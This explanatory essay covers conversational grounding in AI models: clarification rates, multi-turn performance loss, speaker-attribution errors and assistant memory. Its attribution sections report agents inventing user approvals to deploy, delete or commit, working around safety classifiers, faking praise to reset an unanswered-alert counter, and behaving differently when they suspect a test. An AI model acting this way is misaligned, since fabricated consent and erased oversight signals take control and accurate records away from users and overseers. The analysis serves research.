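| Group | What it signals | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | The speaker has understood | The expected next turn, including acknowledgements and follow-ups |
| Disambiguating | The speaker is unsure, or is guarding against a misunderstanding | Clarification; over-response, which gives more than the other person asked for |
| Addressing | Something has gone wrong | Repair ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"); reformulation of the same request; restarting the conversation |

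GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, with these results:

| | Chats with models | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

In addition, among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour.

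Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, but their comparison is between assistants and users, who have different roles. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. The ratio for follow-ups has a similar problem, because ordinary user requests such as "Can you make it longer?" count as follow-ups.

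The differences in repairs and over-responses are larger, but they are hard to interpret. MultiWOZ customers had a set task, such as booking a hotel, which takes only a few details. WildChat users wanted stories, code and advice, which involve much more to specify and revise. Even a good human assistant would probably have faced more corrections from WildChat users. The researchers warn that the differences in tasks make direct comparison difficult. A fairer test would have people answer WildChat requests.

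The lowest figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels. The researchers compared its labels with their own for 108 messages, of which only seven were clarifications. Its F1 score for clarifications was 0.67, so the actual difference between the rates reported as 2% and 6% may be larger or smaller.

### Do misunderstandings lead to more misunderstandings?

In WildChat, the probability that a user's first turn contained an addressing act was 0.12. When it did, the probability that the next turn also contained one was 0.30. The corresponding probabilities in Bing Chat were 0.08 and 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, which would make an early check especially valuable.

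The same figures could arise even if one failure never caused another. Suppose four in five conversations are easy, with a 5% chance of a correction at each turn, and one in five is hard, with a 40% chance. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12. Two thirds of the corrections come from hard conversations, so after one correction the chance of another is 2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.28, which is close to the figure for WildChat. An early correction is therefore a useful warning sign, but we cannot tell from these data whether preventing it would prevent the later ones.

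### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues also tried to predict trouble. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to forecast from a user's message which kind of grounding act the user's next message would contain. This is difficult because much depends on the assistant's reply, which the model didn't see. On the scale that Wagner used for false premises, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained model scored 0.61, and GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51.

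They then used the forecaster to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They kept messages for which its forecast had been correct and took those with the strongest forecasts. The forecast determines what the assistant should do:

- If the user is likely to build on the answer, as with a request to name a blog, the assistant should ask a follow-up question.
- If the user is likely to correct or clarify something, as with "I need to remove a heart", the assistant should ask for clarification.
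- If no grounding act is likely, as with a request to convert one data type to another, the assistant should just answer.

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23% on the test portion. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed only an answer and about 2% of the others. Since 139 of the 578 test messages needed only an answer, a program that never asked anything would have scored 24%.

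The researchers then used a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask for clarification or add a follow-up question. The model's score rose to 54%, twice that of the best unaided model. But half of the test messages (291 of 578) call for clarification, so a program that always asked for it would have scored 50%, only slightly less. The test also favored the forecaster somewhat, because a similar forecaster had chosen the answers counted as correct.

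RIFTS measures whether a model asks a clarifying question, but not whether the question is useful. It also assumes that if a user would have clarified something after an answer, the assistant should have asked first. That is reasonable for "I need to remove a heart", which might concern surgery or a line of code. It is less clearly reasonable for another test message, "What causes tailbone pain?", because the user may have wanted a list of common causes. Still, the low scores show that these models almost never asked, even when a request made little sense on its own.

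### Early answers that models don't revise

A wrong guess would matter less if the assistant dropped it once the user supplied the missing information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested whether assistants do this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

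In one problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight. Over five messages, the assistant learns that:

1. the user wants to know how long it will be until Jay is ready;
2. he is preparing for a fight with his sister;
3. he makes 20 snowballs an hour;
4. he needs 60;
5. two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the answer seems to be three hours. The fifth message means Jay gains only 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. An assistant that has already said "three hours" has to drop its assumption that nothing melts.

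In one study, 15 models each attempted every problem ten times. On average, they scored 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when they received the original instruction. Models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause of the drop.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, let S be the set of scores from the ten runs. The researchers defined

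aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

A model can average 60% on ten problems in different ways. If it always solves six and never solves the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each problem in six runs out of ten, both are 100. When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still reach the right answer, but they did so much less consistently from one conversation to the next.

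Early answers were associated with lower scores. In the code and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it did so in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so differences between the problems may account for part of this gap. In the other four tasks, the models usually attempted an answer at the first turn.

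Better evidence comes from an experiment that repeated all the information at the end. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| How the model received the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier pieces each turn | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then a final message with all of them | 76.6 |

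In the last case, the final message contained everything the model needed, but the model still scored 14 points lower than when it was given the list without the earlier conversation. Forgetting the user's words therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The conversation also included the model's own earlier answers, and Laban and colleagues found that models relied on these too heavily. Longer responses tended to contain more assumptions, which could confuse a model about which requirements had come from the user and which from itself.

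In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues explain that the assistant could ask a clarifying question and the simulated user could respond with the relevant piece of information. They also point out that the assistant had an advantage in the longer conversations, because it could answer at every turn and they counted its best answer. But nobody told the models that more information was coming, and a person who asks an apparently complete question and then keeps adding conditions would mislead a human assistant too. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes a related argument, attributing the drop in performance to a breakdown in interaction between user and model rather than a lack of capability.

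### Results on newer models

The original experiment tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team has since repeated it on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to a February 2026 news report in The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The original paper won an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The committee discussed the age of the paper's models but judged that its conclusions still applied (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

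Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found smaller losses on a different task. They split up 750 questions that require combining several facts, and gave ten models access to documents through seven search methods. Revealing the questions piece by piece lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average and raised unreliability by 47%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the ten, lost 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, but its results still varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

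Some of this loss came from rewording the question rather than from the conversation itself. With the best search method, rewording accounted for all of the loss, because the new wording turned up worse documents. Without documents, the models lost 4 points, 2.5 of them because of the rewording. But even when both versions of a question led to all the right documents, the models' answers were 11.6 points worse in the gradual version, so having the evidence did not ensure that they combined it correctly.

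Models show a related weakness in programming conversations, where they can break behaviour the user has already specified while working on something else. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns in which the user kept adding or changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

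Scale Labs, which runs the multi-turn conversation benchmark MultiChallenge, describes recent progress as modest. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66%, GPT-5.1 Thinking 63% and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking 59%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores may understate what current assistants can do. Training also seems able to reduce the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the performance that small models lost when instructions arrived in pieces.

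The older counts of clarifying questions are less reliable for current assistants because they come from models from 2023 to early 2025 that had little or no instruction to ask. Some products now ask before starting a long task, and in Sikaroudi's airline tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 always got confirmation from cooperative customers, as its policy required. Such checks depend partly on the developer's instructions, so a model's default behaviour may be a poor guide to how a product built on it behaves.

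### Solving a puzzle together

Most of these experiments used a text or a simulation in place of a user, but in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. In each pair, one partner (the helper) could see a target pattern of four pieces and gave instructions to the other (the worker), who had to recreate it from a set of 24 similar pieces. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same pieces in different arrangements. The model was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. Half the helpers could see the worker's progress.

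In earlier experiments with pairs of people, partners who could not see the work asked more questions and made more repairs to compensate. Over several rounds, pairs also settled on short names for the pieces. With GPT-4.1, pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they did not improve from one puzzle to the next. They clarified and repaired less when they had no shared view than when they had one, and without it they mostly accepted what the other had said.

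Two conversations in the logs suggest why people may have stopped checking. In one, without a shared view, the model told a participant where to put a piece, and the participant asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the participant's progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking what the board looked like. In the other, a participant told the model to rotate a piece after placing it, and had to repeat this in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues call this forgetting a repair, but the arrangement had changed, so the earlier instruction was not enough to establish that the same rotation applied.

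People adapted more than the model did. Some adopted GPT-4.1's identification numbers for the pieces, such as "ID16", while the model kept using full descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", even after a shorter name would have been clear.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and it used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models or instructions might produce different results. No human pairs did the same task, so the comparison with humans relies on earlier experiments, many of which used speech. People acknowledge each other and ask questions less often when typing than when speaking, which may explain some of the difference.

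### Why "I understand" is weak evidence

The results of the two studies of grounding acts seem to conflict on acknowledgements. *Grounding Gaps* found that GPT-3.5 produced far fewer than people did, while *Navigating Rifts* found that models produced too many. The results probably differ because *Grounding Gaps* counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, such as "I see". Models rarely send these. They more often write "I understand" and answer in the same message, and that answer may rest on a misunderstanding.

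As with silence, the strength of an acknowledgement as evidence depends on how often the speaker would give one without having understood. Suppose that a listener understands 80% of requests. A person might say "got it" after 90% of the requests they understand and 20% of those they don't. The probability that they have understood, given that they said it, is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

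If a model says "got it" after 90% of the requests it interprets correctly and 85% of the others, the same calculation gives a 0.81 probability that it interpreted the request correctly, so the user learns almost nothing from the words. These rates are invented, but the real ones may well be close together for many models. A model can misread a request without showing any doubt, and training may have taught it to begin with a polite acknowledgement whether or not it has understood. Shaikh and colleagues warn that frequent acknowledgements give users a false sense that the model has understood, and note that the same users have to repair many misunderstandings.

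A restatement is more useful because the user can check and correct it. In the dinner exchange, "Got it!" would fit any interpretation of the remark about the loud restaurant, while "I'll look for somewhere quiet" shows what the assistant has inferred. But as Traum pointed out, repeating someone's words is weak evidence of understanding. Poelitz and colleagues add that models can pick up a partner's vocabulary without any shared plan or goal, so their benchmark also scores whether the pieces end up in the right places. The corresponding test for the dinner is whether the assistant suggests quiet restaurants, including several turns later.

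## Do models keep track of who said what?

An assistant makes an attribution error when it credits a statement to the wrong party. This is different from misreading a request while still knowing that it came from the user. If the assistant in the dinner exchange wrote, "You told me to pay the deposit", it would be treating its own unanswered offer as the user's instruction. A user who reads that sentence can object, but an agent working unattended may pay the deposit before anyone notices the error.

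### How a chat reaches a model

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one continuous stretch of text. The software around the model, often called the harness, prepares this text for every reply:

1. It keeps a list of messages and gives each one a role. The usual roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user", "assistant", and "tool" for results such as a list of free tables.
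2. It joins the messages together, placing a marker that names the role before each message and a marker that ends the turn after it.
3. At the very end, it adds the marker that opens an assistant's turn.
4. The model continues the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, until it produces the marker that ends the turn.
5. The harness stops the model there, saves the new text as an assistant message and waits for the user.

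At each step of the fourth stage, the model calculates P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. This calculation is the same no matter whose turn it is. Before developers train a model as an assistant, it learns to predict all kinds of text, including both sides of conversations. If the assistant has just offered to pay a deposit and ended its turn, a likely continuation is the marker that opens the user's turn, followed by something like "Yes, please." Normally the model doesn't generate this text, because the harness has already stopped it.

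A comment on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same point. The commenter writes that without the markers, a model would receive text with no sign that it was a conversation, and might continue writing the user's part. The commenter has often seen this in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants.

A model with markers could still write the user's part if the harness failed to stop it. It could also leave out the marker that ends its turn and continue in the user's voice. The harness would then save the user's supposed reply as part of the assistant's message. The next time the model read the conversation, the markers would correctly show that the assistant wrote the reply, but the wording would suggest that the user did.

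False credit can therefore arise in at least three ways, each of which leaves a different record:

| What goes wrong | What the saved conversation contains |
|---|---|
| The harness gives the assistant's words the wrong role | The assistant's words, marked as the user's |
| The model writes a reply for the user | A reply in the user's voice, marked as the assistant's |
| The model misreports the conversation | No such reply, only a later claim that the user gave one |

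The confusion can also begin later, if an assistant stores its own proposal in memory and reads it back as the user's instruction.

### Reports from users

Gareth Dwyer, a software developer, described two cases in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026). In one, from January, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to preview a draft article and tell him its five worst errors. Claude listed five typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and republished the article.

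In the other case, Claude had failed to complete a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered as though it were Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!" and added that he would check the Paris route himself.

His follow-up in April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar reports from other people. A Reddit user said that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 was a rented AI processor) and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. Someone else shared a transcript in which Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval, although the user had not replied.

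The LessWrong discussion, also from April 2026, began with two people who had Claude Code monitor training runs in a loop. Between checks, Claude sometimes wrote a message to itself that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. The two saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Another participant had a similar experience with Opus 4.6 in March. Claude had asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's history) and whether to update a file of standing instructions. When a background task finished, a reply appeared that approved both and named a new default setting for future experiments. The participant interrupted to say they had not typed it. Claude agreed that this was strange and said it had changed nothing. The invented reply went further than treating silence as consent, because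 it included a decision Claude had not asked about.

Claude's account of where a message came from is poor evidence. It insisted that Dwyer had written the instruction to deploy, but immediately deferred to the LessWrong participant. In both cases, it may have been relying only on the conversation text and what the user had just said about it.

These reports show that the error happens, but not how often. As Dwyer notes, people may notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented "thanks" at the end of a finished task would probably go unreported. Most of the evidence is also screenshots, which show how a product displayed the conversation. One would need the marked-up text that the model received to tell whether the harness or the model made the mistake.

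### Cases found by a developer

Developers can search far more conversations than any user sees. Anthropic monitors its internal use of its models, including test runs, and reports the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The card describes three statements that Fable 5.1 falsely attributed to people:

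- An approval: it quoted the user as approving a deletion, in words the user had never written. The card leaves it unclear whether the user ever approved the deletion in other words.
- Authorship: it stated that the user had personally written a code review and its six inline comments. The user had written none of it, and had only said "post".
- Praise: it was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and set the count back to zero.

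The praise sounds the least serious, but the count existed to show that nobody was responding, and one invented response erased that information.

The card gives a frequency for the class of events to which each case belongs:

| Cases | Class of events | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|---|
| The approval and the authorship | Working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user intended | Below 0.01% |
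| The praise | Erratic but fairly harmless behaviour | Below 0.001% |

Neither figure measures attribution errors. One of the three examples in the first class involves no false statement about a user, and the second class includes web addresses the model copied wrongly. Both classes would also leave out an invented remark that broke no rule and didn't look erratic.

The figures also describe completions, which are single responses from the model. An agent can produce hundreds of them during one task. If each has a probability p of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in n completions is

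1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.0001, the upper limit for the first class, and n at 500, this comes to about 5%. The true figure is probably lower, since 0.01% is a ceiling and errors may cluster in a few sessions. But most completions give the model no occasion to invent an approval. Suppose one completion in 200 follows an unanswered request for permission. An overall rate of 0.01% would then mean that the model invented an approval after 2% of those requests. The rate per unanswered request would be more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended.

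Automated monitoring can also miss false attributions, because an invented quotation may look natural and a monitor has to compare it with everything the user wrote to recognise it. Anthropic's staff may use the models differently from its customers, and the company decides which examples to publish. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than an earlier model to distort the user's intentions when instructing other agents, but says changes to Anthropic's own safeguards and instructions could explain the difference. Such distortions matter because the agents receiving the instructions often can't see the user's messages to check them.

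### Results from simulated tests

Anthropic also runs an automated audit of how models behave in simulated situations. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates inputs" less often in this audit than earlier models did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, defines input hallucinations as a model misrepresenting its own context, for example by claiming to have tools that nobody gave it. A model could therefore improve on this measure and still misquote users. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit contained relatively few very long tasks or tasks with several agents, but the LessWrong cases arose in long-running loops and the false claim of authorship concerned work split between agents.

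Later models seem to respect limits better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside the boundaries it is given. The company also extended its tests to longer tasks and to situations modelled on real incidents. Inventing a user's approval is only one of many ways to overstep a boundary, so this result does not show that false attributions became rarer.

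Models may also behave differently in an audit because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judging model found internal signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model is more careful about approvals when it suspects a test, false attributions will look rarer in the audit than they are in ordinary use.

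### Do models rely on the markers?

A model can reliably keep speakers apart only if it uses the role markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probes on text that contained no conversations, then used them to estimate which role the model was assigning to each passage of a real conversation.

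Writing style affected the probes' scores more than the markers did. When the researchers put text written like a user's message between the markers for tool results, the score for "user" stayed between 76% and 88%, while the score for "tool" never rose above 20%. Style also outweighed the markers for text that resembled the private reasoning models write before they answer. This text scored 83% on average as the model's own reasoning when it had no markers, and still scored 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's.

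This may explain why Claude told Dwyer, "that was your message". "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, so the model could have taken it for the user's even if the markers labeled it as the assistant's. But the experiment did not test user-style text inside an assistant's turn. Probes also only show what information a model's activations contain, and the model may not act on all of it.

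Models that listen to speech have a comparable weakness. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) found that leading speech models infer who said something from the words and neglect the voice. The researchers then trained a model specifically to attribute speech, and it also did better on other tests with several speakers. In *MSU-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about recorded conversations, choosing the wrong speaker accounted for 67% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors in the second tier of questions and 53% of MiMoAudio's. Qwen3-Omni, which the researchers consider less capable, more often chose "unknown". These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they don't mean that Gemini confused speakers more often than the others did.

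An assistant that confuses two people who share it can cause practical problems. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such situations, describes assistants in homes, cars and care settings that linked one person's conversation history to somebody else. Voice assistants have also mistaken a nearby speaker for the main user and let that person alter a request. However, the speakers in all this research are human, and a model that confuses two similar voices might still never confuse a user's words with its own.

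### Why do models put words in a user's mouth?

People who have discussed these cases have suggested four explanations, which lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The harness gives messages the wrong role | The text sent to the model has the assistant's words under the user's role. The error comes and goes with versions of the software |
| The model continues the user's part | Invented replies appear where a user would normally speak, and agree or refuse about as often as real users do |
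| The conversation is very long | The same final exchange produces more errors when more text comes before it |
| The model has a motive to finish the task | Invented replies nearly always allow what the model was about to do, and become rarer when it needs no permission |

Dwyer at first suspected that the harness was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude was so sure of itself. The timing seemed to fit, since he saw the problem several times in one day and then not for months. But mislabelling would not explain why the reply about the flights thanked Claude and said "I'll check Skyscanner manually", which is an odd thing for a model to write while reasoning about its own task. After the article spread, readers told Dwyer of similar problems with other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website, and he added their doubts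 to the article.

A harness can also cause confusion by deleting a model's earlier reasoning. Many systems do this when the user sends a new message, according to another LessWrong post, *Many reasoning models lose access to their CoT between turns*. If a model decided in its reasoning that some typos were deliberate, it might later see that it had left them in but not why, and conclude that the user had told it to. Nobody has shown that this happened in any of the reported cases. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in the post, says that Opus models from 4.5 onwards keep their reasoning by default, but the post's author suspects from informal tests that Claude Code discards it anyway.

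The idea that the model continues the user's part fits the invented replies best. In the flight search, and in the LessWrong case about committing work, Claude had just asked a question, so an answer from the user was the natural continuation. In the monitoring loops, the user had been silent for a long time. The word "Human:" is ordinary text, so the model could write it without producing the marker that opens a user's turn. The idea fits the false quotation in the system card less well, because there the model was making a claim about what the user had supposedly already said, not supplying the next line of dialogue.

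According to Dwyer, the problem seems to happen when a conversation approaches the limit of the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. But longer conversations contain more replies, and so more chances for an error, so people would notice this pattern even if the risk per reply never changed. Length would also explain only when the errors happen, not why. A long conversation might weaken the influence of the markers and make the model more likely to continue the user's part.

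A commenter on LessWrong suggested why a model might invent a user's permission. Training can teach models to get high scores by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a test, while also teaching them to follow instructions. If a model invented permission to skip the test, it would no longer face a conflict between the two. The false approval in Anthropic's system card is the best evidence for this view. The model's experiment needed the computing capacity that the deletion would free, and the model had mentioned the deletion before it had any approval. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. The invented praise is harder to explain this way, since resetting the counter didn't help complete any task.

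Many of the invented replies say "yes", but real users also say "yes" to most offers. If users accept 80% of offers, a model that merely imitated them would produce ten approvals in a row with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten invented approvals would therefore be weak evidence for the motive explanation, and weaker still because people probably report approvals more readily than refusals.

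The explanations could all be true, and different cases may have different causes. Researchers could tell them apart by replaying one conversation many times up to an unanswered question and varying the harness, the amount of earlier text, and whether the model needs permission to continue, one at a time. They would have to inspect the marked-up text as well as the model's behaviour, because a user's screen looks the same whether the harness mislabelled a reply or the model invented it.

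## What happens to an unanswered proposal once it is stored in memory?

An assistant with long-term memory writes notes about each conversation and reads them in later ones, so it can turn its own proposal into the user's instruction without inventing a message from the user. Suppose the user in the dinner exchange never answers the assistant's offer, but the assistant stores the note "User wants deposits paid from the saved card." A month later, the user asks for a table at another restaurant, and the assistant follows the note and pays the deposit without asking.

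### Writing, retrieval and action

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, describe an agent with memory as a pipeline:

H → M → M̃ → â

H is the history of conversations, M is what the system stores, M̃ is the part it retrieves for a new request, and â is the action the agent takes. The three arrows are the three steps:

1. Writing. A model extracts notes from the conversation. ChatGPT may do this at every turn and Claude at the end of a session, according to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of memories that influence answers they shouldn't.
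2. Retrieval. Many products simply put all the notes into the prompt of each new conversation. Others search for the few notes closest in meaning to the request.
3. Action. The model reads the request and the retrieved notes, and decides what to do.

The user never answered the offer to pay the deposit, and the system can lose or ignore that fact at any step. The note may record the offer but not that it went unanswered. The system may store both the offer and the question about parking but retrieve only the offer. The model may also have the whole exchange in its context and still pay the deposit.

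Most memory tests score only the final answer, so they don't show which step failed. *HaluMem* (2025) scores extraction, updating and question answering separately, and found weaknesses in all three. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one step at a time with a perfect version. Suppose a system answers 50% of questions correctly, 70% when it always retrieves the right notes, and 90% when it receives the right passages from the original conversations. Then retrieval accounts for 20 points of the loss, writing the notes for another 20, and the model's use of the information for the last 10.

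Their tests also show why users may not notice such failures. When a task depended on a remembered detail and the agent got that detail wrong, it usually still gave a reply that looked complete. Only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail.

### What ChatGPT stores

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about real users. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data under European data-protection law and donated it to research, and 65 of them had stored memories.

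Only 84 memories (4%) followed a user request containing a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted, but users are less likely to check a memory they didn't ask for.

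To find out how faithful the memories were, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each one with what the user had written and rate it from 5 to 1:

| Rating | Share of memories | What the user asked or said | What ChatGPT stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, directly stated | 77%, with rating 4 | Had already removed the Senate's power to dissolve the House in a model | The same |
| 4, paraphrased or summarised | | Wanted help with questions for a job interview | Is preparing for the interview |
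| 3, logically inferred | 14% | What does this remark by Schopenhauer mean? | Is exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject |
| 2, weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana" |
| 1, unsupported or contradicted | 4% | Wanted a cover letter, and uploaded a file | The user's name |

The shares come from comparing each memory with the user's full history, while most of the examples come from a version that used only the latest message.

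The 77% figure is a better guide than Dash and colleagues' headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. The 84% comes from a cruder measure, the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. That share was only 47% when the researchers searched just the latest message, and it tends to rise with the amount of text searched. The history also included earlier memories, so a mistake that ChatGPT had stored twice could count as grounded the second time. A note about deposits and the saved card would also score well if the user had ever mentioned both, regardless of what they had agreed to.

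The remaining 23% consists of reasonable inferences (14%) and memories with little or no support (9%, or about 185 entries). Some of the memories in the second group are probably true. For example, the name in the table may well have come from the uploaded file, which GPT-4o did not see. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memories, which are fragments of what the user said, from inferences, which are conclusions the system drew. It argues that an interface should keep the two apart and let users trace each to its source. ChatGPT writes both as notes in the same form. If a later conversation contains the note "User likes Nirvana", the model cannot tell from it that the user only asked for bands like Nirvana.

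About half of the memories (52%) recorded something psychological, such as an emotion, belief or intention. Of these, 73% contained a desire, defined broadly to include preferences and goals. Recorded desires matter most for unanswered proposals, because an agent that reads what a user wants has a reason to act.

The audit did not count how many memories came from ChatGPT's own suggestions, but one memory it gives as an example may have. A user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, and ChatGPT stored that the person was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message did not mention that job, so ChatGPT may have proposed it, and the user may or may not have liked the idea.

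### One proposal, five histories

To measure what happens to such proposals, Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. Half concern preferences, and the rest concern tasks the assistant would take over or conventions it would follow. In one, the user mentions an invitation, and the assistant offers to accept it and adds that from now on "I'll RSVP yes to invitations directly whenever your calendar is free." Each scenario has five versions:

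| Version | What happens after the user mentions the invitation |
|---|---|
| Accepted (G) | The user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward" |
| Unacknowledged (I) | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans |
| Scoped (S) | The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class |
| Revised (R) | The user agrees, then in a later conversation tells the assistant to ask first |
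| Absent (N) | The assistant never makes the proposal |

Later, the user mentions that a colleague has invited them for birthday drinks and that their calendar is free. The agent should accept the invitation in the first version, but ask the user before accepting in the unacknowledged and scoped versions.

The test has 800 instances, five versions of each of 160 scenarios. The researchers placed the scenarios in histories of 18 conversations spread over two to five months, with unrelated small talk in between. They also made sure that nobody had acknowledged the proposals labeled as unacknowledged, counting even a bare "okay" or a reply that built on the proposal with a word like "also" as acceptance.

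An agent could get half of these cases right without paying any attention to the user's reply, so the main measure scores them in pairs. Let s(x) be 1 if the agent acts correctly in instance x and 0 if it doesn't. Sensitivity is

Sens = (1 / |D_GI|) · Σᵢ s(xᵢᴳ) · s(xᵢᴵ)

where D_GI is the set of pairs in which acceptance changes the right action. Multiplying the two scores means that a pair counts only if the agent gets both halves right. For the birthday drinks:

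| How the agent behaves | User had accepted | User had ignored it | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the invitation | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Accepts only if the user agreed to the arrangement | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The first two agents would each score 50% on ordinary accuracy. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between accepting and asking would have an average Sensitivity of 0.25.

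Contextual Selectivity works the same way for arrangements with a limited scope:

Sel = (1 / |D_S|) · Σᵢ s(xᵢⁱⁿ) · s(xᵢᵒᵘᵗ)

Here both halves have the same history but different requests. The agent should accept an invitation from a friend in the painting class and ask about one from a colleague. A third measure, false common ground, is the share of ignored proposals that the agent carries out.

### Low scores with every memory system

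The researchers tested four memory systems, each with GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash as the model that acts. They also tested each model with no memory and with the complete history. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models:

| What the agent had | Sensitivity | Contextual Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.00–0.10 | 0.02–0.10 |
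| Full history | 0.03–0.14 | 0.05–0.43 |
| Mem0 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.03–0.23 |
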